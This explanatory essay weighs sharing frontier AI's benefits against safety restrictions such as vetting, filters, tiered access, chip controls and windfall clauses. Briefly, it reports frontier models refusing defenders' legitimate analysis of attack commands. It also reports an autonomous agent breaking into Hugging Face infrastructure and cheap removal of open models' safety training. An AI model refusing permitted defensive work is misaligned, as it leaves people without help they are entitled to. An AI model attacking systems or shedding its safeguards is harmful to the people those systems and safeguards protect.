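# Benefit sharing for frontier AI and its conflict with safety restrictions

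## What do benefit sharing and safety restrictions each involve?

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give people outside the leading AI companies and countries more of AI's gains than markets deliver. Debate about it mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, chiefly in the United States and China. The same companies and their governments restrict who may use the systems and who may buy the chips that run them, because a model that helps a programmer repair a network can also help someone else break into it. Benefit sharing and safety restrictions therefore often involve decisions about access to the same models and chips.

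In June 2024, a ransomware attack on South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service cut off patient records, disrupted diagnostics and forced hospitals to cancel surgeries (allAfrica, 2026). Suppose a hospital network in a poor country wants to prevent a similar attack by using an AI model to find weaknesses in its software before a criminal does. The American developer Anthropic has such a model, Claude Mythos, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) includes the teams who defend hospitals among those the company hopes to reach. But Anthropic allows only users it has vetted to use the model for advanced security work.

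Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an applicant needs a paid account, a photo ID, and the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff use multi-factor sign-in and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Both rules tighten on 15 December 2026. A large, well-funded hospital group could easily meet these conditions, but a small network with one overworked administrator might not, because it must already have some of the security practice it wants help with. Anthropic aims to answer the simplest applications within two days. It retains data on use to monitor for abuse, though some customers are exempt. Applicants that Anthropic turns down can still use the generally available models, whose safeguards may block parts of the job.

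### Three things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate international access" to the economic and wider social gains from AI. The paper, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, is the standard overview of the subject. The word "accelerate" matters because AI also spreads without such efforts. By the time the paper appeared, people in over 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models. But AI reaches some places slowly through the market. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income per head in low-income countries. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 50% of the population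 used AI in some countries, but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

It is not always clear what counts as benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues include charging less in poorer countries, though a company may do this only to maximise its profit, as streaming services do. They list three channels for sharing: what goes into an AI system, the system itself, and the money it earns.

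Development resources are the inputs used to build AI, namely compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI, is the most contested. Governments could pool compute and grant time on it, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or donors could pay the cloud bills of developers in poor countries. Each input is of little use without the others. A data centre needs engineers to train models, for example, and engineers tend to leave the country where they trained. Of the AI researchers who trained in India, reportedly only one in five were still there in 2022.

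Access means using a system that someone else has built. A user can reach it through an application such as a chatbot, through a programming interface that lets software send requests to the model (an API), or by downloading the model. Subsidies, lower prices for poorer countries and research into making models cheaper to run widen access, but they don't help the roughly one-third of the world's population without reliable internet.

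Sharing financial proceeds means that a company gives away part of its profits, or a government taxes them and spends the revenue abroad. The best-known private version is the windfall clause, a binding promise to give away a rising share of profits if they become extraordinarily large. Recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. Foreign aid is a poor precedent, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in 2023.

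### Why anyone wants to share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing, and people who use the same phrase can want quite different outcomes.

Many want economic growth and better public services, such as health care, in low- and middle-income countries. Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, identified organisations that use frontier AI in health and found that only about a third of them work in these countries, where simpler applications remain more common. It judged that those that do tend to show the most promise, partly because disease is more widespread there and each improvement in care does more good.

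Others care about technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. They worry that hospitals, tax offices and schools could end up running on systems that a foreign company or state can switch off. A generous subsidy for those systems would increase this dependence.

Governments of frontier states, the countries that host the leading developers, may share benefits to win markets and allies, or to persuade other countries to adopt safety standards. For example, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. Sharing can also improve common security, as when a state gives away defensive software to keep attacks from spreading across borders.

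The channels do not serve these motives equally well. In a summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis tie development resources to self-determination, since a country needs chips and engineers to build its own systems. They rate money as the most flexible channel for recipients but doubt that it answers concerns about self-determination. Access suits the growth motive because it is the quickest way to bring working tools to a clinic or a ministry. It also suits geopolitical aims because the provider can attach conditions and withdraw the access, but this alarms those who want self-determination. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that leverage over recipients is an advantage for geopolitical aims and a danger to self-determination.

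### What the restrictions are for

Most restrictions on models are misuse controls, which stop harmful use through measures such as filters, identity checks and limits on who may use a model. Controls on chips apply earlier, by limiting who can build or run a powerful model.

Filters are the most common control. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds separate software that blocks dangerous questions or answers. The main worries are that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

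A filter screens the text of a request, which may not show its purpose, so it also blocks people with good reasons. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of downloadable models, describes a case from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Its staff sent the attacker's commands to commercial frontier models for analysis, but the models refused, apparently because the material looked like an attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model they ran on their own machines. The paper reports that Hugging Face still recommended that providers keep their filters, and that defenders hold a vetted model of their own in reserve.

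Tiered access deals with the guessing problem by giving users different versions or capabilities of a model according to how far the provider has vetted them. Anthropic's programme has three levels, ranging from defensive work to authorised attacks on the most sensitive systems, such as power grids. The US government helps review applications for the highest level. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose extending tiered access to all AI. Small teaching models would be open to everyone, stronger research models to registered users, and frontier models only to vetted organisations whose use the host records. They want national AI safety institutes, rather than the companies, to define the tiers.

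A developer can also withhold a model from general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers obtained a model of similar strength. The benefit of such a delay depends on how long attackers lack a comparable model, and a hospital outside the group also has to wait for access.

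Chip controls are a form of compute governance, which steers AI development by controlling who obtains compute and what they do with it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, with help from Japan and the Netherlands. The main aim is to keep rival states, especially China, from building systems that would threaten American security, although Dennis and colleagues see economic interests at work too. The same chip can be used to model crop disease or design a weapon, so export rules based on the product cannot separate the two uses. Cloud providers can control use more precisely because they can rent out computing time and check what kind of work runs on it. This lets a donor share compute while monitoring its use.

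### Who can watch, and who can switch it off

Safety depends heavily on where the model runs. Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and the user sends it requests. A finished application offers even narrower access, because the user gets a tool for one task and may never interact with the model directly.

| Form of access | What the user receives | Can the provider monitor use? | Can the provider withdraw it? |
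|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model itself, to run and alter | No | No |
| Hosted access | Answers to the user's own requests | Yes | Yes |
| Finished application | One kind of output, such as a suggested software repair | Yes, if the model behind it is hosted | Yes, if the model behind it is hosted |

A model's host can limit the rate of use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and close accounts, but Toh and Jain point out that it loses all these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. People can also remove the safeguards built into the model. In one experiment Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. Developers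 can hide identifying marks in a model to trace its descendants, but this does not let them recall copies, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges the marks harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

These features appeal to the hospital network. It could run an open model on its own servers, keep patient data in the building and adapt the model to local languages. Nobody abroad could cut it off, because no one can recall open weights, which is also what makes them hazardous. Hosted access offers no such assurance, since the provider can withdraw it or a government can order the provider to do so. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*, reported that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

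Some arrangements fall in between. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied countries train a frontier model together and then transfer it to a licensed body in each member state, which would host it for local users. The weights would stay private, but the power to cut off a user would rest with a body in that user's own country. Anthropic is instead building Mythos into finished security products whose users receive a repair or an alert and cannot ask the model for anything else, because it believes the greatest risk comes from direct access. A hospital could get much of what it needs from such a product if its supplier offers one at a price it can afford.

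### What "owe" can mean

People who believe AI companies owe the world a return may mean a moral, legal or self-imposed obligation, and the hospital's position differs under each.

The moral claim is the broadest. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to make it. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would bear this duty. Their claim allows inventors to earn more than others and rules out only exclusive benefit. It doesn't specify how people should benefit, so it does not by itself entitle the hospital to Mythos or any other particular model. Cheap access to a safer alternative, or money, might satisfy it. The next section covers the grounds for the claim.

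Legal obligations are narrower and fall mainly on states. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) repeats this right and requires the parties to take steps towards the spread of science. States can also create legal duties by exchange. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, anyone who uses another country's biological material must have permission and share the gains, so the supplying country can trade access for benefits instead of relying on goodwill.

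Self-imposed obligations are promises that companies make about their own conduct. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Dennis and colleagues note that this form does not oblige the company to give away profits above any threshold. A windfall clause would go further by turning a company's promise into a contract that others can enforce. Without such a contract, the hospital has only its customer agreement, and the verification programme's terms let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

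### Which channels the restrictions touch

Filters, vetting and withheld release directly restrict the access channel, and chip controls directly restrict development resources. No comparable safety rule restricts cash transfers, which is the main reason to distinguish the three channels. Proposals to share profits and to share model weights may answer the same moral claim, but only sharing weights gives a capability to people who didn't have it.

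Restrictions still affect the money channel indirectly. A developer that holds back a model, or a chipmaker that loses export markets, may have less profit to share. Recipients who spend their money on chips or frontier models face the same controls as other buyers. Money also cannot replace the other channels when the aim is self-determination, since a country can receive a large annual payment and still have no say over the systems it depends on. The hospital network would still need to be vetted, but a grant could fund a paid account and a second administrator, and its application might then succeed.

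## Do AI developers owe the public a return?

People who think AI developers owe the public something give at least six reasons. These reasons differ on who owes, who may collect and in what form, and under some of them very little would go to the poor countries that most calls for benefit sharing are meant to help.

### The public helped to build it

The most familiar argument starts from what the public put in:

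1. Developers built frontier AI partly from things the public supplied, including writing, pictures, code, publicly funded research and subsidised infrastructure.
2. Whoever supplies an essential part of a product has a claim to some of what it earns, unless they have already had their payment or gave their part away.
3. Most of these suppliers had no payment and made no such gift.
4. So developers owe them a share of the earnings.

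Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote for other purposes, and Canadian public money helped sustain neural network research when industry took little interest. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), households that share a grid with data centres also pay a substantial part of the cost of serving them through their electricity bills. One reason is that a utility that sells power cheaply to a data centre has to make up the difference from its other customers.

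Premise 3 is weaker. Governments fund basic science so that anyone can use the results, and a drug company that relies on published biology doesn't normally owe royalties to the taxpayers who paid for it. Someone who answers a programming question on a public forum also expects strangers to use the answer. But nobody who did so in 2012 expected to be training a system that might replace paid programmers, so perhaps they didn't offer their answers for that use. That reply seems fair for writing, pictures and code, but it is less convincing for published science, which was partly meant to allow unforeseen commercial uses.

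Even if the argument works, it entitles each individual to very little, because removing one person's writing from the training data would leave the model much the same. The claim makes more sense as a collective one, which developers could meet by paying into a public fund or giving shares to the state that subsidised them.

Paying people according to their contribution also favours those who are already well off, since it rewards people who wrote a great deal online in widely used languages and taxpayers in states with large research budgets. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have few digital resources, even after adjusting for income and internet access. A Chichewa speaker in Malawi may get a worse model because there is little Chichewa text to train on, and would get a smaller payment for the same reason if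 payments strictly followed contribution.

Poor countries may have another kind of contribution claim, for instance where their mines supply the minerals in AI hardware. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) complain in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that talk of "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. If they are right, a company that pays these countries is giving them what it owes rather than being generous.

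### Everyone bears the risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed what he called the common good principle for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As worded in *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes on the book, the principle is that developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and follow widely shared ethical ideals. It gives developers a goal but no formula for dividing the gains.

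*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of later work by Bostrom, argues that anyone who forces others to take a risk should compensate them with a share of any reward. Existential risks affect everyone, including farmers who have never used a computer and had no say in the matter, so by this argument everyone should get a share.

On this view, the developers who create the risk owe the public a return, and plausibly so do the governments that let them. They owe it to all living people in roughly equal measure, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone. The resulting distribution would be very different from one based on contribution. The World Bank counts 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, so equal shares per person would send about four-fifths of the money there.

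But people would receive a share of the gains only if things go well, and anyone killed would receive nothing. Someone who objects to the risk may want the right to refuse it. Medical researchers can't promise a patient a share of a drug's profits and then put them in a dangerous trial without their consent. If building superintelligence is like that, the argument supports a veto, and a share of the gains is at most one of the terms on which people might agree.

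A veto for each of eight billion people would stop almost any technology. The usual solution is for governments to consent on their citizens' behalf, subject to safety rules. That would give countries outside the frontier states a claim to a say in the rules as well as to money.

The risk from frontier AI differs from the everyday risks that people often impose on each other without owing anything in return. An airline doesn't owe a dividend to everyone who lives under its flight paths, but the risk to them is tiny, many of them fly too, and insurers can pay for the damage if a plane comes down. No insurer could pay for the end of humanity, and most of the people at risk from AI will never build an AI system. The argument for a return is therefore stronger the more serious the risk is, and a reader who thinks the chance of catastrophe negligible has little reason to accept it. In the foreword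 to the World Bank's report, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to leave it to the rich world to agonise over whether AI will doom humanity. His advice is about where to direct attention, and countries that follow it would still bear whatever risk exists.

Applied to jobs, the same reasoning favours richer countries. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, against 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. A fund that compensated workers for this risk would, on average, pay more per worker in Germany than in Ghana.

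### Extreme profits are partly luck

Suppose one company reaches a decisive capability three months before its rivals and earns a fortune. Its staff worked hard, but so did its rivals' staff, so much of the difference between that fortune and an ordinary profit comes from timing and circumstance. If nobody deserves what luck alone has brought them, the company has no strong claim to keep the part of its profit that came from luck.

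Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong property rights, replied to arguments of this type in the 1970s that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. The winner of a fair raffle, for example, is entitled to the prize without deserving it. Also, although luck weakens the developer's claim to the money, it doesn't follow that the public or anyone else deserves it.

Treating the arrangement as insurance helps to fill the gap. Most people would prefer a guaranteed moderate share to a small chance of a huge one, because the first million dollars does more for a person than the thousandth. So before anyone knows who will win, even potential winners have a reason to agree to pool some of the gains. The notes in *Superintelligence 28* record Bostrom's view that collaboration should start early for a similar reason, while people still don't know who will benefit more. They add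 that this is difficult because few people think the project is important at that stage.

Much of that ignorance has gone since 2014, because everyone can now see which companies lead. Hardly anyone expects the winner to come from Kenya, so a resident of Nairobi can't offer a Californian investor much insurance. The leading companies could still gain from a bargain with each other, because it is unclear which of them will win or whether anyone's profits will be extreme. The case for including everyone else relies more and more on fairness and less on self-interest. Under either argument, the winner owes money only if its profits pass a high threshold, as in a windfall clause.

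### Human rights and company promises

The human-rights argument is that everyone has a right to share in the benefits of frontier AI because it is a scientific advance. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights entitle everyone to share in the benefits of science.

It is hard to find anyone who is obliged to act on this right. The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it. China has ratified it, but the United States signed in 1977 and never did. Developers aren't parties to it. Under the United Nations' guiding principles for business, companies should respect human rights, which mostly means not violating them. States that are bound must work towards the right in steps, within their available resources and through international cooperation. This obligation is so flexible that it is hard to say when a state has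 breached it. In practice, people in a country such as Malawi have their first claim against their own state.

Both documents also protect authors' moral and material interests in their own work. The UN committee that oversees the Covenant said in 2005 that companies' intellectual property doesn't count as a human right, so this provision is unlikely to help developers defend their ownership of a model. It may do more to protect a novelist whose books were in the training data.

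When a company has promised to benefit everyone, it is at least clear who owes the public a return. OpenAI made this promise in its 2018 charter, and Dennis and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's mission is likewise to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Companies should keep their promises, but it is unclear what they promised here, since either a free chatbot or a cheque for every person on Earth might count. It is also unclear who could complain of a breach. Donors who gave money and staff who took jobs because of the promise have a better case than the public at large, most of whom never heard of it. OpenAI also warned in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, so it never promised open access. It has since changed the ownership structure that it built to keep its commitment.

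### The rich should help the poor

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in a 1972 essay that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to Dennis and colleagues, and at the current rate of progress 590 million still will in 2030. Very rich AI companies and their owners could help many of these people at little cost to themselves, so they ought to do it.

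The cost would look even smaller if AI made its owners as rich as some expect. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* uses the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for the related idea that a tiny fraction of an enormous fortune could do much to meet goals with diminishing returns to further resources, such as a guaranteed income for everyone.

The argument from need isn't specific to AI. The heir to an oil fortune owes as much as an equally rich AI founder, and an AI company that loses money may owe nothing. So although need is a very good reason to send money to poor countries, it is a poor reason to single out AI developers as donors or frontier AI as the gift. The World Bank describes Rori, an AI tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it gained almost a year's worth of maths, at a cost that could be as low as $5 each. A donor who cares about need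 should fund Rori before frontier models, and should fund something other than AI if it does more good.

### Don't they already pay tax?

AI companies pay tax on their profits, their staff pay tax on their salaries, and governments spend the money on the public. One could say that this is how every industry repays what it took from society, and that AI needs no special arrangement.

Ordinary tax is a good answer for taxpayers who funded research in the country where the company pays its tax, but not for people abroad, who see the money only if that government chooses to give it away. Most rich governments miss the United Nations target for foreign aid. Ordinary tax also doesn't depend on risk, so a company that endangers the whole world pays the same rate as one that endangers no one.

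The objector can reply that governments should then raise taxes and aid budgets, still without a separate AI duty. Dennis and colleagues accept that this may be enough if AI produces a large part of a country's output or speeds up growth generally, but they doubt that voters would support it. The objection is still partly right, because someone who argues from contribution, luck or need should be indifferent between a special payment from developers and a tax that sends the same sum to the same people.

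### Don't users get most of the value?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations over the postwar period up to 2001. He counted as their share only profits beyond the normal return to investment and risk-taking, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

The figure depends on the share of the surplus an innovator captures in the first year, about 7%, and on how fast that share shrinks, about 20% a year, as patents expire and competitors imitate the product or improve on it. After ten years the innovator captures less than 1%. At the average rate, a company that made $22 billion of such profit would have left about $978 billion of value for other people, so it seems odd to say that it has yet to give anything back.

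AI companies may keep a larger or smaller share than average. Nordhaus expected the share to vary widely, from close to nothing in weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, to a large fraction in pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. AI's share may be low, because software is cheap to copy and rivals have tended to catch up with each new model. But very few companies own the most advanced models, chips and data centres, and a developer that stayed far ahead could keep much more. Investors have misjudged the share before. During the dot-com boom, shares in technology companies rose in value by close to $6 trillion, which would have made sense if innovators could keep 90% of the surplus. On Nordhaus's estimates, innovators could expect about $400 billion.

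His result is a problem for the argument from contribution, because the public may already get most of what it helped to create. It matters less to the argument from luck, which applies only to extreme profits, when a company has kept far more than usual. The result also doesn't show who gets the other 98%. Much of it goes to the people who use the technology, so a country where few people use AI gets little of it.

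### Won't markets spread AI anyway?

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that benefit sharing is redundant because AI is spreading fast and getting cheaper. They tested this in early 2025 using the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models. A month of moderate use, with a million tokens (fragments of words) sent and a million received, cost about $18. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. To bring it down to 1%, the price would have to fall by 89% for India and 94% for Ethiopia.

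Falls of that size are quite possible for a model of fixed ability, though the best model of the day usually costs more. In October 2026, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* said that powerful tools had become cheaper and more widely available, and that technology itself was no longer the biggest bottleneck. But price still matters, as firms surveyed for the World Bank's main report gave high costs and lack of knowledge as the main reasons for not adopting AI.

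Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI. The 2025 figures below come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The most recent figures come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
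|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Both sides can cite these figures. The gap in use between North and South has widened in every period, but use in the North has stayed at about 1.75 to 1.8 times use in the South, and in the latest quarter it grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms. If the South kept adding 0.8 percentage points a quarter, it would reach the North's present level in about four years. That would be quick by historical standards, since the World Bank estimates that the internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries and electricity about 40.

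Averages for the whole Global South overstate AI use in the poorest countries. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI use was below 10% in some of the least developed countries, and estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. About 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are offline, according to the World Bank. Where people use AI, they may use it in more limited ways. About 23% of India's formal firms say they use it. The American figure is 43%, and India is even further behind in advanced uses.

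Markets are spreading AI quickly to people who already have electricity, an internet connection and some money, and slowly to everyone else. Those left out would gain little from a discount on a frontier model and more from money for cables and electricity. The objection that markets make benefit sharing redundant also does not address some of the arguments for it. For example, someone whose writing helped train a model, and who now pays $20 a month to use it, still hasn't received a share of the earnings.

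### A share of the value, or the capability itself?

The hospital network described earlier wants to use Claude Mythos to find weaknesses in its software. If every argument above succeeds, does the network have a right to the model?

Contribution and luck give the public a claim to money at most. A bricklayer who helped build a bank should be paid, but has no claim to a key to the vault. Need is a stronger basis for claiming access to frontier models, because only a few companies have them and some needs may require one. But a hospital needs software that criminals can't break into, and a finished product that repairs the software would provide that. The human right to the benefits of science doesn't require access to the models either. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights allows states to limit its rights by law for the general welfare, and people benefit from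 virology without having access to smallpox samples.

The argument that the public is owed a return for bearing AI's risks counts against giving everyone access. Dennis and colleagues warn that harm from misuse would cross borders and could be worse in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond. A developer that gave everyone a dangerous capability to compensate them for bearing risk would increase that risk. Bostrom himself doesn't treat benefit for all as settling the question of access. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly good for society but its later effects complex, and thought that whether openness is desirable might depend on how much weight future generations get.

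The hospital also has a complaint about the restriction itself. The hospital goes without a useful tool so that everyone can be safer, and it suffers heavily if attackers get a comparable model first. A state that quarantines a healthy traveller should at least provide food and a bed. By the same reasoning, whoever withholds the model owes the hospital some other protection, such as early repairs, help with vetting or money for security staff.

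Governments that want technological self-determination will find this inadequate, and Wiaterek and Snoeij report that countries outside the rich world emphasise control over AI. But a country can run its schools and tax offices on models well short of the frontier. The World Bank advises buying from suppliers in several countries and ensuring that one system can replace another, which governments can do without anyone handing over a model that can break into a power grid.

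## How would a windfall clause work?

Some of the arguments above imply that a company owes the public money only if its profits become extreme. A company can commit in advance to paying in that case by signing a windfall clause. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the idea in the most detail in *The Windfall Clause*. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, partly with OpenAI funding, and admitted that they weren't very confident that companies should adopt such a clause.

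### From profit to payment

The amount a firm owes each year depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce that year. A fixed dollar threshold would go out of date, because a profit that looks huge now might be ordinary in a much larger economy. Profit here means income before tax, including that of subsidiaries.

The rates work like income tax brackets, so a firm pays each rate only on the part of its profit in that bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative example in which a firm pays nothing on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

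Suppose a firm's profit in 2026 equals 2% of gross world product. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of about $126.3 trillion that year at market exchange rates, so the firm's profit would be about $2.53 trillion.

| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | $126 billion | 0% | $0 |
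| From 0.1% to 1% | $1,137 billion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| From 1% to 2% | $1,263 billion | 20% | $252.6 billion |
| Whole profit | $2,526 billion | 10.5% on average | $264.0 billion |

Nearly all of the payment comes from the third bracket. A firm that made 1% of gross world product would pay only $11.4 billion, less than a hundredth of its profit. The 1% rate is roughly what a typical large American company gives to charity. It lets the firm and the recipients practice while the sums are small. A firm that has been paying for years will also find it harder to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding. Because the total rises smoothly, the firm always keeps more when it earns more.

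O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached the third bracket. In 2018 Apple made about 0.06% of gross world product, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had passed 0.1%. The largest technology companies have grown since, but the third bracket now starts at about $1.26 trillion in annual profit.

The amount owed also depends on how many firms share the profits. If four firms each made 0.5% of gross world product, their combined profit would be the same $2.53 trillion, but together they would pay only about $20 billion. A windfall clause therefore addresses the case where one company takes an enormous share, and does little if AI profits are spread across several very rich companies.

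### Who signs, and who gets the money

The clause is a contract between the firm and a distributor, which will receive the money and spend it or pass it on. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as publicising the firm's gifts, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even a one-sided promise would probably bind the firm, because American courts have traditionally enforced pledges to charities. Some states, including California and New York, also require that somebody has acted on the pledge, and setting up the distributor should meet that requirement.

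O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three bodies that could distribute the money. One is a fund whose expert managers would give grants to the projects that do the most for human welfare. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would finance teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, under an oversight board that might include governments, AI firms and elected representatives.

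The choice makes a large difference to recipients. The $264 billion in the example would give each of the world's eight billion people $33 for the year, or each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty about $377, a little over a dollar a day. The fund could give cash to people in extreme poverty or spend the money on malaria prevention, which may do more good. The fund would give its managers a great deal of power, so the proposal includes several checks on them. Managers would come from different countries, more than one would have to approve each grant, and an outside party would have a contractual right to sue them for misusing the money.

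### Why signing early is cheap

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter paper on the same proposal, specifies that the promise should take effect before any firm has a serious prospect of windfall profits. At that stage, a firm is promising money it will probably never have, and any payment would be far in the future.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. (They use 2010 dollars.) If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year under their brackets, forever. They discount future payments by 10% a year, roughly what it costs an internet company to raise capital, which gives a present value of $65 billion. Multiplying that by the 1% chance of having to pay gives an expected cost of about $650 million. That is about 60% more than the cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave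 that year.

Signing immediately earns the firm goodwill from customers and staff, and perhaps lowers the risk that a government will seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one, though a leading AI researcher seems very unlikely to accept a pay cut of that size because of a clause that will probably never pay out.

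The low price depends on the windfall being unlikely and distant. If a firm had a 10% chance of owing the $264 billion payment from the worked example every year, starting ten years from now, the same method would put the cost of the promise at about $92 billion today. It isn't clear that any amount of goodwill is worth that much. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this problem and called their project time-sensitive, since a firm that can see a windfall coming has much less reason to sign.

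### May directors give away shareholders' money?

Directors must act in the interests of the company, so promising to donate hundreds of billions of dollars could expose them to a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues nevertheless think that the law of Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated, allows directors to sign a windfall clause.

Delaware's courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and they accept that a gift can benefit a company indirectly, such as by improving its reputation. But they require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and as a guide they have used the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as 10% of taxable income. The payment in the worked example is 10.5% of pre-tax profit, and a firm that made 10% of gross world product would pay about 18%. A judge who looked only at the year of payment might well find the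 gift too large.

The reply is that a judge should assess the decision by the circumstances when the directors made it. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stock options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier that year investors had valued the company at $100 million. The pay was absurd in hindsight, but the options were worth little at the time and the grant was probably appropriate. By the same reasoning, a windfall clause is a reasonable gift if its expected cost at signing is small compared with its expected benefits.

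Shareholders would also have trouble undoing the promise. They would normally have three years from signing to bring a claim, and Delaware's courts are reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent party such as the distributor. The argument seems sound for a firm that signs when a windfall is remote, but it is much weaker when the expected cost is $92 billion, because directors would have to name benefits of comparable size. O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at China, where company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities and officials encourage corporate giving, but none of them was an expert in Chinese law.

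### Would it make a race safer?

The original aim of the clause was fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether it could also make companies more careful. They added the clause to a mathematical model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had published in 2016.

In the model, several firms compete to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Each firm is therefore tempted to cut safety to win, and the others respond by cutting theirs.

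How much safety firms sacrifice depends on the model's "enmity" parameter, which measures how bad it is for a firm when a rival wins. At 0, a rival's victory is as good for the firm as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its capability lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A firm with a large lead can therefore be more careful, while high enmity makes all firms more willing to take risks.

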